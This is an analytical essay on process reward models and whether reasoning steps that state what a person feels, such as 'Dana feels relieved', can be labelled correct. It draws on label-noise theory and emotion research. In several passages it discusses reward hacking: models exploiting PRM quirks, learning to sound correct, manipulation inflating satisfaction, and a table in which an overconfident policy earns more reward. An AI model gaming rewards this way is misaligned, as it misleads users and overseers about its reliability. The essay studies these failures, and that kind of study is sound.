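# Process supervision of emotional inference: can a step be labelled correct when nobody can check it?

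## Process supervision and the task of reading another person's emotions

Process supervision trains AI language models by giving feedback on each step of their written reasoning, not only on the final answer. Researchers developed it on mathematics problems, where a person who knows the subject can check whether each step is correct. Since 2025 they have also applied it to reasoning about people, including steps that state what somebody feels.

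Take a short example. Dana writes to a friend that her landlord has returned £850 of her £1,200 deposit and that she is "just glad it's over". A model that has to draft the friend's reply might reason as follows:

1. The landlord kept £1,200 − £850 = £350.
2. Dana writes that she is glad the matter is over.
3. Dana feels relieved.
4. The reply should share her relief and leave the £350 alone.

An annotator can check step 1 with one subtraction and step 2 by glancing at the message. If the model had written £450 in step 1, anyone could show the mistake. For step 3, the annotator has only the message, which Dana may have written wearily, in anger, or to stop her friend from asking more. Most people would probably still mark the step correct, since it fits her words. Step 3 is an emotional inference step, meaning a reasoning step that states what another person feels, and step 4 depends on it.

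### Training and using a process reward model

The older and simpler kind of feedback is the outcome reward, which depends only on the final result. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one and returns 1 or 0. This takes almost no effort, but a 0 after twenty steps doesn't show which step failed, and a solution with bad reasoning can still get a 1. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a solution to a problem about face masks in which the model writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2 and arrives at the correct total of 12. An outcome reward gives that solution full marks, whereas process supervision would mark the sentence about days as an error.

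Nobody can mark by hand every step that a model writes during training, so developers train a second model to do the marking. This is the process reward model, or PRM. It reads the problem and the steps so far and returns a score $q_t$ between 0 and 1, its estimate that step $t$ is correct. Its training data are steps with labels, $y_t = 1$ for correct and $y_t = 0$ for incorrect, and the common training objective, which Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, write out in full, is the average over all labelled steps of the binary cross-entropy loss:

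$$L_t = -\left[\,y_t \log q_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-q_t)\,\right]$$

If the label is 1, the loss is about 0.11 when the PRM scores the step at 0.9 and 2.3 when it scores the step at 0.1. Training lowers the average loss by moving the scores closer to the labels. The correctness of a step affects the loss only through the label $y_t$. A PRM trained on "Dana feels relieved" with a label of 1 therefore learns to give high scores to similar steps, whatever Dana actually felt.

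Developers use a trained PRM for selection and for reinforcement learning. In selection, a model writes many candidate solutions to a problem and the developers use the PRM to pick the best. This requires a single score per solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the step scores together, while *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes the lowest. A solution whose steps score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.6 gets 0.56 from the product and 0.6 from the minimum. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward after each step and is trained to earn more of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reward as $r_t = \log q_t$, which is close to zero for a step that the PRM scores near 1 and strongly negative for one that it scores near 0.

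A bad PRM does more harm in reinforcement learning than when it only selects among answers. In selection, it can choose badly, but only among answers that the model would have written anyway. In reinforcement learning, the model adapts to the PRM, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model in training can exploit a PRM's systematic quirks without reasoning any better. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, if the PRM rewards steps that merely look plausible, the model "may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable". That warning is about reasoning in general, but it applies more strongly to emotional inference, where an outsider can assess little besides plausibility.

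### Where step labels come from

The most direct source of step labels is people. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had annotators label the steps in solutions that a model built on GPT-4 had written to problems from MATH, a dataset of hard mathematics problems. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, and for most of the project they stopped at the first wrong step. Under their instructions, an acceptable step had to be appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contain "only computations that can be verified easily". They labelled an acceptable step positive if it moved the solution forward and neutral if it did not. All other steps were negative. To join the main phase, annotators had to label 30 screening questions and match the researchers' own labels at least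 75 per cent of the time.

Wang and colleagues label steps without annotators. They define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate that potential, they stop the solution after the step, have a model finish it $N$ times, and compare each ending with the known answer. The step's "hard" label is 1 if at least one ending is correct, and its "soft" label is the share of endings that are correct. If three of eight continuations succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. The team checked the labels against 160 steps they had marked by hand. When a large model wrote four continuations per step, the hard labels were right 86 per cent of the time. More continuations made them less accurate, because a model with enough attempts will sometimes reach the right answer despite a bad step. These labels measure whether a step could still lead to the right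 answer, and Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hard2Verify* that this differs from whether the step is correct.

A third source is another model acting as judge. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) has a model check each solution 16 times without an answer key and takes the majority verdict on each step. On 788 steps that the researchers had labelled themselves, the majority verdict matched their labels 89 per cent of the time, and a single check did so 76 per cent of the time. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a model judge outside mathematics, to label the steps of a system that searches documents to answer questions. Its research team marked 50 of the system's runs by the same criteria and agreed with the judge on 84 per cent of steps.

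*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared all three sources of labels on ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step in a solution. Human labels did best with the least data (264,000 examples, against 860,000 from the model judge). The model judge came second, and sampled continuations did worst despite having the most data. Wang and colleagues had reported the opposite on MATH, where their automatic labels beat the human labels in PRM800K. They attribute this to the size of their dataset and to a mismatch, since PRM800K contains solutions by GPT-4 and their PRM had to rank solutions by weaker open models. They also used a different measure, counting how often the PRM picked a solution with the right final answer, and labels derived from final answers should do well at that. Finding the faulty step, as ProcessBench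 requires, is closer to what process supervision is meant to do.

### From the first comparisons to 2026

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a task in ordinary language, using grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, separately, how often a solution with a correct final answer contained a faulty step. The final-answer error rates were close, at 23.5 per cent for a model that learned from answers alone and 22.3 per cent for one that learned to imitate worked solutions. The difference in reasoning was larger, with faulty steps in 19.8 per cent of the first model's correct-answer solutions and 11.4 per cent of the second's. These reasoning figures are uncertain because the raters sometimes disagreed. Depending on whether one rater or both had to see an error, the first could be anything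 from 7.9 to 31.7 per cent and the second anything from 4.8 to 18.0.

Six months later, Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more labels, and obtained the result that made PRMs popular. Their PRM chose among 1,860 candidate solutions per problem and picked a correct one for 78.2 per cent of 500 held-out MATH problems. It beat a reward model trained on final answers and a majority vote among the candidates, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. On more than 200 newly released exam questions in physics, chemistry, calculus and contest mathematics, the PRM scored 72.9 per cent and the outcome-trained model scored 63.8 per cent. The team did not use the PRM for reinforcement learning. They wrote that nobody knew how broadly the results would hold outside mathematics.

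Reinforcement learning then moved largely away from process supervision. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 mainly with rule-based rewards for final answers and format. It had tried PRMs early on and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) collects the reasons from the company's report: in general reasoning it is hard to define a step, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and a learned step reward can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes such hacking with a different learned reward, a model that scored helpfulness. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested several ways of splitting reasoning into steps and rewarding them, across three model sizes and two datasets, and none helped.

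PRMs remain in use, however. Gan and colleagues credit final-answer rewards with much of the recent progress in reasoning models, but note that PRMs can help when every sampled answer to a hard problem is wrong. Every answer then earns the same final-answer reward, so common training methods that compare answers with one another give the model nothing to learn from. Rahman and colleagues found that reward from their best PRM raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 47.4 per cent, compared with 43.9 per cent for reward from the true final answers. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) list applications in code, translation, robotics, web agents, medicine and finance. They rate PRMs above outcome reward models for locating errors and guiding search, but below them for cost, transfer to new domains and resistance to reward hacking. Another survey,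 *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), calls obtaining reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation the central challenge for the method.

### What mathematics supplies and a feeling does not

All of this work relies on the fact that a step in a mathematical derivation is right or wrong regardless of who reads it. If two annotators disagree about whether 1,200 − 850 is 350, the one who denies it is mistaken. Some steps can be checked without any human or model judgement. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its labels for proof steps on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically.

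Experts can also find out which steps are right, though it may take a lot of work. Uesato and colleagues accepted only 21 of 91 candidate annotators, even for grade-school problems. For Pandit and colleagues, labelling 1,860 steps in olympiad-level proofs took three rounds of review and over 500 hours of work by annotators, most of whom had advanced degrees. Their labels revealed that a PRM that had led the field on ProcessBench with a score of 78.3 scored only 37.3 on the new material, and that weaker verifiers marked nearly every step correct.

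Finally, researchers can find and correct mistakes in the labels. In one solution that Uesato and colleagues print, an annotator had marked an error where the model had only left a step blank; the researchers reread the solution and judged it correct. The final answer is a further check, since a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer. Their reward model trained only on final answers agreed with human step labels more often (85 per cent) than with final-answer labels (77 per cent). They caution that this may be specific to mathematics. In other domains, they write, bad behaviour can help to produce a highly rated outcome, as when manipulation raises users' reported satisfaction.

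Three terms help in judging how much of this carries over to step 3. The *target* is the person whose thoughts or feelings are in question, here Dana. An *observer* is anyone else who judges what the target feels, including a paid annotator or a model. A *self-report* is the target's own statement or rating of what they feel or felt.

Arguably the emotional inference step has the first property. Dana was in some state when she wrote, and an annotator's mark does not change it, although it is hard to say what would make "relieved" the correct word for that state. The step lacks the second property. An expert in algebra can work through the derivation and see that it fails, but an experienced therapist can only guess at Dana's feelings. The therapist may well guess better than a student would, but both have only the same two facts and one remark. The obvious further evidence is Dana's self-report.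 Psychologists collect self-reports in laboratory studies of empathic accuracy, but annotators ordinarily lack them.

A second reading of Dana's message will catch a step that says the landlord apologised, because the message contains no apology. It will not settle whether "relieved" is correct, since a second annotator who disagrees adds another opinion but no new evidence. The screening test for PRM800K would also measure something different here. Matching the researchers' answers in mathematics shows some ability to find errors, while matching them on Dana's message shows a tendency to read people as the researchers do.

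Sampled continuations don't solve the problem either, because they need a known answer and a reply to Dana has none. One could write an answer key ("Dana feels relieved"), but whoever writes it is also an observer. One could instead let the conversation continue and see how it ends, but that requires Dana, or a model playing her, at every continuation. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) already considers sampling continuations unreliable for agents that interact with users, and infeasible once their tasks grow long and complex. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that the correctness of an agent's single action is seldom clear-cut, so developers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes. The outcome is weak evidence here, because a warm reply may please Dana even if she was never relieved, and the step that wrongly inferred relief would then be credited.

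*VersaPRM* (2025), which extends PRMs to several domains beyond mathematics, counts a step as good only if it is correct and can be verified through common knowledge, simple calculation or a quick reference. A step that takes extensive effort to verify counts as bad. Under a strict reading of this rubric, every emotional inference step is bad, including the true ones. A looser reading accepts common knowledge as verification, so "Dana feels relieved" passes because people who write what Dana wrote are usually relieved, although this generalisation doesn't establish that Dana is.

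### Reliability and validity

Labels can be reliable without being valid. *Reliability* is how far repeated or independent judgements agree, and *validity* is how far a judgement measures what its users want it to measure.

Researchers often express reliability as kappa, the agreement between raters after a correction for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. In Uesato and colleagues' study, raters who had to find the first wrong step in solutions to the training problems agreed 92 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. That kappa is slightly inflated, because the team had used the same data to remove weak raters. When raters had to say whether a solution with a correct final answer was sound throughout, they still agreed 87 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.34. Most of those solutions were sound, so two raters who approved nearly everything would agree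 on about 80 per cent of them by chance. The team's explanation is that a wrong final answer usually goes with a clear mistake, whereas a faulty step on the way to a right answer can be subtle. Reliability can therefore be poor even in grade-school arithmetic, but there raters' disagreements can be resolved by checking the arithmetic, as the team did by hand for its validation data.

When annotators label feelings, high agreement among them can be more misleading than low agreement. Suppose that a hundred people each reply "I'm fine, don't worry about it" after a friend cancels dinner. A model reasons each time that the writer is not upset, and five annotators mark all hundred steps correct. When someone later asks the writers in private, sixty say that they were hurt. If we take them at their word, sixty of the labels are wrong even though the annotators agreed on every one. Adding annotators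 or reading more closely would not help, because the words are the same in every message.

The usual quality checks would miss this. The 84 per cent in *PRO-Step* is agreement between two judges applying the same criteria, so it measures reliability. It is reassuring there because anyone can look up the facts behind a search question. The same figure for a dataset such as SER, in which people labelled each step of empathic reasoning, would not show how many of the shared labels were wrong. A PRM trained on the hundred messages would learn to score "the writer is not upset" close to 1, and it would appear to make no mistakes when tested on new labels from the same five annotators.

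## What could make a statement about someone's feelings correct

Tom has slept badly since he started a new job, and he describes the problem to an online support service. The adviser suggests that he write down his worries before bed. Tom types "thanks, I'll try that" and closes the chat. A model reviewing the conversation writes the step "Tom feels reassured", and an annotator has to mark it correct or incorrect.

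Someone who objects that this step has no ground truth could mean any of three things. The first is that Tom either was or was not reassured, but the annotator can't see which. The label is then true or false, but nobody has checked it. Better evidence would reduce the errors, and one could count them by asking people like Tom. A cautious annotator could write 0.6 instead of 1, meaning a 60 per cent chance that Tom was reassured.

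Or the fact itself may be partly indeterminate. Suppose Tom was a little less tense, somewhat bored and mostly tired, and nothing about him settles whether that amounts to reassurance. More evidence would not help, and a forced choice between 1 and 0 would be more precise than the feeling was. A label of 0.6 would now mean that the word fits moderately well. *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion* (Cowen and Keltner, 2018) supports something like this view. In its data, reported experiences shade into one another across categories that researchers have traditionally kept apart, such as fear and disgust. Some statements, such as "Tom is ecstatic", would still be false.

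Finally, there may be several legitimate standards that disagree. Tom would tell a researcher that he felt reassured, while his partner, who saw his face as he closed the laptop, would say that he felt fobbed off. If Tom's report and his partner's judgment are both legitimate standards, the annotator can't label the step until the developer says which to apply. That choice depends on what the model is for, and more evidence about Tom wouldn't settle it. If a dataset mixes standards without recording which one was used for each label, two identical steps can have opposite labels even though no annotator made a mistake.

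### Theories of emotion

Psychologists disagree about how far there is a hidden fact to find about what someone feels. Basic-emotion theorists are the most committed to one, regarding a small number of emotions as biological states, each with its own physiology and function. Van Heijst and colleagues (2023) report a consensus among them on at least happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust. On their view, if Tom was afraid of another night awake, that was a fact about his body and brain whether or not he noticed it. But reassurance and many other feelings that come up in support conversations aren't on the list.

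According to appraisal theories, an emotion arises from how a person evaluates a situation: whether it is new, whether it helps or hinders their aims, and whether they can cope with it. Whether a statement about Tom's feelings is correct would then depend largely on his evaluations, such as whether he thought the notebook might work. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes an extension of the theory in which observers first infer these evaluations and then name the emotion. A model could reason in the same order. The step "Tom expects the notebook to help" is narrower than "Tom feels reassured", but an annotator can't see his expectations either.

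Constructionists hold that the brain makes an emotion by categorising bodily sensations in context, using concepts it has learned. On this view no fixed state lies behind each emotion word, so two episodes of anger may have little in common physically. *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* concludes that researchers cannot consistently identify emotions from faces or physiology, and that self-report should therefore take priority. There is still a fact about Tom, namely how his brain categorised the moment. If his brain did not categorise it as anything like reassurance, an annotator who chooses that word has not detected a feeling that Tom overlooked.

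All three theories place the emotion in Tom. *The relational ground of emotion* criticizes basic-emotion theory for this, arguing that even its expanded versions assume an individual biological subject. If some emotions belong to relations between people, no amount of information about Tom alone would show whether the step is correct. Of all these positions, basic-emotion theory fits binary labels best, but only for the few emotions it covers.

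### Asking the person

The obvious way to find out whether Tom felt reassured is to ask him. The encyclopedia entry *Self-Knowledge* credits Descartes with drawing attention to people's privileged access to their current conscious states, including felt emotions. Tom can know how he feels without inferring it from what he typed, as everyone else must, so his answer has an authority that no annotator's can have. *Framing Subjective Emotion Reports as Dynamic Affective Decisions* calls self-report the only direct measure of subjective affective experience, but notes that researchers also distrust it.

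Much of the distrust of self-reports goes back to Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They reviewed experiments in which a treatment had changed people's behaviour or physiology, and looked at what the participants reported. In one, people with a phobia of snakes watched slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The beat quickened at a slide announcing an electric shock, but never at pictures of snakes. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who thought the sounds were just noise, yet they did not report less fear of snakes. In most of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, the groups did not differ significantly in what they said about their feelings or motives.

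On one account, people explain their own reactions much as an outsider would, by picking a plausible cause. Insomniacs, for example, blamed stress or chronic anxiety and overlooked smaller causes, such as an overheated room or smoking just before bed.

This is mainly evidence about causes. Nisbett and Wilson distinguish the contents of the mind from its processes. They accept that people know their current sensations, and that almost all psychologists and philosophers would say people know their own emotions better than an observer does. The snake experiment is harder to classify. The participants may have been less afraid without realising it, or they may have been just as afraid but readier to approach, in which case their reports were right. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's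 article mixed, because it is perhaps the most cited article in recent consciousness studies but no empirical research programme had continued its work. Von Eckhardt (2017), in *Introspection, psychology of*, discusses the article alongside the work of Ericsson and Simon, who modelled how people produce introspective reports and used the model to identify when the reports are reliable.

When a model's reasoning states both what someone feels and why, the two claims should be labelled separately. If a model writes "Tom feels reassured because the advice was practical", Tom's word is good evidence that he feels reassured, but much weaker evidence that the practical advice is the reason.

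Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, goes further than Nisbett and Wilson and argues that people make gross mistakes even about their current experience. In one example, his wife remarks that he seems angry about being stuck with the dishes again. He sincerely looks for anger in himself and finds none. He says that he is wrong, as he usually is in such situations, and that his wife reads his face better than he introspects. He also asks whether joy always feels the same and whether emotional experience has a location in the body, and he doubts that many people can answer with confidence.

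The questions about joy do little to undermine Tom's report, since he can know that he was reassured without knowing where in his body he felt it. The dishes example is a more serious challenge to the report. Yet Schwitzgebel can count himself wrong only by trusting his wife's reading over his own. She could see his face and knew him from their marriage, while the annotator has only four words from a stranger.

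A more ordinary weakness is that Tom's answer depends on how he is asked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who wrongly believes they are angry because a normally reliable friend told them so. Their self-knowledge has failed, but arguably not their introspection, since the belief came from the friend. If the support service asks "Did we put your mind at rest?", Tom may say yes because the question suggests it, or to be polite. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) note in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* that some people have alexithymia, which means they cannot express what they feel in emotion words. Tom's answer next week may also differ from his answer tonight. Even so, if someone asks him soon and neutrally what he felt, his answer is at least as good a test of correctness as any other single standard.

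### Observers and typical reactions

If nobody has asked Tom how he feels, developers can rely instead on agreement among observers. This is defensible partly because emotion words have public meanings. Children learn "reassured" from people who apply it to others based on what those others say and do, and a whole community could hardly be wrong about how to use its own word. Observers also sometimes notice what the target misses, as with the dishes. And if the developer wants a reply that most readers would find fitting, it helps to know how most readers interpret Tom's message.

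But observers' agreement on a word does not establish what the person feels, although Barrett and colleagues note that researchers often call such agreement "accuracy". The consensus also changes with what the observers see. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, participants rated photographs of actors for 13 emotions, and their ratings depended on whether they saw the face alone or with the scenario the actor was portraying. Annotators who read only Tom's last line might agree that he is grateful. If they also read that writing things down usually keeps him awake, they might agree that he has given up on the conversation.

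One could instead ask how most people would feel in Tom's situation, whatever his own reaction. Researchers rely on this standard whenever they show participants a snake and assume that it frightens them. Anyone can describe the situation, and where most people react alike, the labels will mostly be right. But the label will be the same for everyone who gets the same advice, including the man who filled a notebook last year and still lay awake, whom the advice may not reassure. Barrett and colleagues describe this problem in experiments, where an electric shock may make someone irritated or curious rather than afraid. An annotator using this standard could properly approve only the step "most people would feel reassured here".

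### Bodies, faces and behaviour

Suppose Tom had been wearing a heart-rate monitor. Bodily measures appeal mainly because they don't depend on his honesty or on anyone's opinion of him. But somebody still has to interpret the readings, and Barrett and colleagues conclude that no objective measure, alone or in combination, reliably and uniquely identifies an emotion. In anger, blood pressure may rise, fall or stay the same, and it can rise in other emotions too. Individual studies find patterns that separate one emotion from another, but later studies fail to reproduce them, even with the same methods. The search is also circular, because a researcher looking for the bodily mark of anger must first decide when participants are angry, usually by relying on their reports or by stipulating it.

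Evidence from faces is more disputed. Barrett and colleagues reviewed studies of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that people also show anger in many other ways, and scowl when they are confused or concentrating. Inferring an emotion from a face requires the probability of the emotion given the movement, which can be low even when the movement is a real clue. In a hypothetical example, people are angry in 10 per cent of episodes, and they scowl in 30 per cent of the angry episodes and 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 episodes, 30 would involve angry scowls and 45 would involve other scowls, so an observer who inferred anger from every scowl would be wrong 60 per cent of the time.

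*Mapping the Passions* (2019), a reply in the same journal, argues that tests of these six emotions do not test everything a facial expression can reveal. People distinguish dozens of emotions in language, and perceive them in distinct expressions of the face, body and voice. It therefore proposes large statistical models that would relate many signals together to what people feel. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* is a study on that scale, using automatic measurements of facial movement in 45,231 videos of people's reactions. Such models may well detect more in a face than a scowl or a smile. But they would still need the other standards, because perceiving an emotion in an expression is an observer's judgement, and a model fitted to what people report feeling uses self-report as its criterion.

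Researchers also disagree about how strongly facial expressions are linked to feelings. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions*, pooled studies of the same six emotions. The average effect size for an emotion occurring together with its full predicted expression was .13, or .23 when they counted partial expressions. The intensities of the reported emotion and the expression correlated at .30. They concluded that the emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted expressions. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) argues that the same results show a substantial association, up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology.

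A calculation helps to explain how the same figures can support both readings. If two quantities follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, and one divides each at its median into a high half and a low half, they agree in a share of cases equal to

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For $r = .30$ this is 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Step labels that are wrong 40 per cent of the time would make poor training data, though the result may be impressive for social psychology.

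Tom's later behaviour is no easier to interpret. He may use the notebook out of desperation, or feel much better and forget about it.

### When an author decides

These difficulties disappear if Tom is a fictional character, because his author can decide that he felt reassured and no further fact could prove her wrong. This standard is the closest to the answer key of a mathematics problem. Someone who designs training data can decide the feelings of thousands of invented people in the same way, and the designer of a simulated person can store the feeling as a variable.

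An author's labels are an answer key only to her fiction, however. She has the reassured Tom say "thanks, I'll try that" because she believes that reassured people talk that way. Whether a PRM trained on her labels infers real people's feelings correctly depends on how well she understands them. The professional actors photographed while working from detailed scenarios portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency, which suggests how much variety there is to capture. A designer who has to create ten thousand characters quickly will probably include less. An author can also stipulate a feeling that nothing in the text supports, in which case her label is correct but a reader could only guess it.

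### Measuring without a perfect criterion

Psychologists have long had to measure attributes for which they lack a perfect criterion, such as intelligence and anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explain how in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They call such an attribute a construct, which researchers postulate in people and expect to show up in test performance. Researchers then predict what should and should not correlate with the test if it measures the construct, and check as many of these predictions as they can.

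Their illustration is an imaginary test of proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, at .45 with their fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense they are, and at .68 with an existing anxiety scale. If the test measured academic ambition instead, its scores should also correlate with social class and vocational aims, and they do not. The case for the test rests on all these results together, so nobody has to treat sweating palms or the fraternity brothers' ratings as the true measure of anxiety.

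The original criterion may even turn out to be one of the weaker indicators. People first judged temperature by touch, and found that mercury expanded roughly in line with what they felt. The thermometer then proved more consistent than touch, since samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. The kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why it worked, and people no longer use touch to check thermometers.

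The same method might work for step labels. For Tom, one could collect his own rating that evening, his partner's impression of his voice, and a note of whether he used the notebook. If all three suggested that he felt reassured, the step should be labelled 1, even though each could be wrong. But their agreement is strong evidence only if they can be wrong independently of one another. Extra annotators add little here because they tend to make the same mistakes, and a model judge that learned from human writing probably makes them too.

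Another problem is that construct validation relies on correlations across many people, while a step label concerns one person at one moment. By the formula above, even the correlation of .68 between the two anxiety tests would put only 74 per cent of people in the same half on both. Researchers can use construct validation to test a labelling procedure. For example, annotators could label several hundred conversations whose participants have also supplied independent evidence of their feelings. Comparing the labels with that evidence would give an estimated error rate for similar conversations, but it would not show whether the label on Tom is one of the errors. Emotion research also has no equivalent of a thermometer. Bodily measures were the natural candidate, but on Barrett and colleagues' evidence they do not yet identify emotions well enough to overrule what people report.

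Disagreement among the indicators can be useful too. Suppose that, over many conversations, people who report feeling reassured also sound calmer but are no more likely to take the advice. Cronbach and Meehl warn that one unexpected correlation does not show whether the fault lies in one of the measures or in the construct. But a whole table of correlations may suggest how to divide the construct. Here, "reassured" might be split into "calmer" and "convinced that the advice will work". Tom could easily have been calmer without being convinced. An annotator with a separate label for each would still need evidence about Tom, but would no longer have to decide how much of each "reassured" requires.

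## What a reward model learns from observers' labels, in theory

An airline finds a passenger's missing suitcase and tells her so by chat. She replies, "That's lovely, thank you for your help." A model reviewing the chat writes the step "the passenger feels relieved". Suppose that many passengers have sent this same reply and that annotators have marked the same step each time. A PRM sees identical text in every case, so it has to give every copy the same score $q$. If annotators accepted the step in a share $a$ of the cases, the average cross-entropy loss over them is

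$$L(q) = -\left[\,a \log q + (1-a)\log(1-q)\,\right]$$

The slope of this curve is $-a/q + (1-a)/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q = a$. The loss is therefore lowest when the score equals the share of observers who accept the step. Suppose, using invented figures, that observers accept "relieved" 90 per cent of the time and that 55 per cent of the passengers were relieved. The loss is 0.33 at a score of 0.9 and 0.62 at a score of 0.55, so training would move a PRM that started at the true figure of 0.55 towards 0.9.

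Real messages seldom repeat word for word, so a PRM has to generalise from similar ones. With enough data and a flexible enough model, its score converges on $a$, the probability, given the text, that an observer would accept the step. Developers usually want $p$, the probability, given the text, that the step is true. A step counts as true if the target would confirm it when asked soon afterwards, in neutral terms. How well $a$ can stand in for $p$ depends on the kind of mistakes observers make.

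### Errors unrelated to content

Let $s$, the sensitivity, be the probability that an observer accepts a true step, and $c$, the specificity, the probability that an observer rejects a false one. Observers then accept true steps at the rate $s$ and false steps at the rate $1-c$, which gives

$$a = sp + (1-c)(1-p) = (1-c) + (s+c-1)\,p$$

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a general version in which $s$ and $c$ may differ from item to item. In the simplest case, they are the same for every text. With $s = 0.9$ and $c = 0.7$, the learned score is then $0.3 + 0.6p$. A step that is certainly false scores 0.3, one with an even chance of being true scores 0.6, and one that is certainly true scores 0.9. These scores are wrong as probabilities but rank the steps correctly, as they do whenever $s + c$ exceeds 1. At exactly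 1 every step gets the same score, and below 1 the order reverses.

A reward model that ranks steps correctly can still lead to errors. With these figures, a developer who accepts every step scored above 0.5 would accept any step with more than a one-in-three chance of being true. Multiplying step scores together can also change the order of whole solutions. If one solution has two steps with probabilities of 0.5 each and another has steps at 1 and 0.24, the first has the higher true product, 0.25 against 0.24, but the second ranks higher on the learned scores, 0.40 against 0.36. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for picking the best of several candidates, but can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one.

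Still, errors of this kind are fairly benign. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed reinforcement learning with a checker that makes random mistakes at fixed rates. In their model, bad answers die out if $s + c - 1$ is positive, take over if it is negative, and drift if it is zero. Its size affects only the speed of learning. In their training runs on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards, the direction of learning changed at zero, as predicted. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, find the same general pattern, with exceptions. One language model trained with the rewards flipped on 40 per cent of questions still scored 72 per cent on a mathematics test, against 76 per cent with clean rewards. Another collapsed with the rewards flipped on 30 per cent, although $s + c - 1$ was still 0.4.

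Emotional inference rarely fits this case. An annotator who has only the text cannot tell which of the passengers who sent the identical reply were relieved, and so must accept the step equally often for those who were and those who weren't. For that text, $s = 1 - c$, so $s + c = 1$ and $p$ drops out of the formula. Menon and colleagues exclude this situation by assuming that every item's label carries some signal. It hardly arises in mathematics, where $p$ is always 0 or 1. An annotator's label on a feeling can carry information about the individual only if the annotator knows something the text leaves out, such as how the passenger sounded on the phone.

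Labels from text alone may still be useful, because observers know something about how people who write in a certain way tend to feel. But a correct ranking now requires that the rate at which observers accept a step rise with $p$ across texts.

### Errors that depend on content

A PRM trained on observers' labels can rank steps in the wrong order. Continuing the invented example, suppose that other passengers reply, "Finally. Three weeks for one suitcase." Observers take this for annoyance and accept "relieved" only 40 per cent of the time, although 75 per cent of these passengers would say that they were relieved. The PRM learns to score "relieved" at 0.90 after the polite reply and 0.40 after the blunt one. The true figures are 0.55 and 0.75, so "relieved" scores higher after the reply where it is less often correct. More labels of the same kind would only reinforce the error.

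Menon and colleagues show that some content-dependent errors preserve the ranking. Their example is an annotator who errs most on the hardest cases, such as a badly written digit that could be a 6 or a 7. The proof also requires a limit on how far the two error rates differ and a signal in every label, which annotators with only the text can't supply. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that, in the general case, any learning method has a worst-case excess error of at least a constant proportional to the average noise rate. They conclude that learning reliably from such labels requires some clean samples or strong assumptions about the data.

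The PRM's error on the polite reply can arise even if the observers read that reply correctly. An annotator who correctly thinks that 55 per cent of such passengers are relieved, and who must choose between "correct" and "incorrect", will choose "correct". If every annotator reasons this way, the PRM learns a score near 1 for a step that is true just over half the time. Asking annotators for a probability would remove this part of the error, but it wouldn't help with the blunt reply, which they do misread.

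What such labels do to the *policy*, the model being trained, depends on what the policy may say. Suppose it states a probability $r$ that the passenger is relieved and earns $1 - (r - y)^2$, where $y$ is the label. With true labels, this rule pays best on average for an honest probability. A flat "relieved" counts as $r = 1$ and earns 1 if the label is 1 and nothing otherwise, so its average reward equals the PRM's score for the step. For the polite reply, the average rewards are:

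| What the policy says | Rewarded by observers' labels | Rewarded by self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| "Relieved", every time | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| "Relieved" for a random 55% of passengers, "not relieved" for the rest | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| "55% likely to be relieved", every time | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| "90% likely to be relieved", every time | 0.91 | 0.63 |

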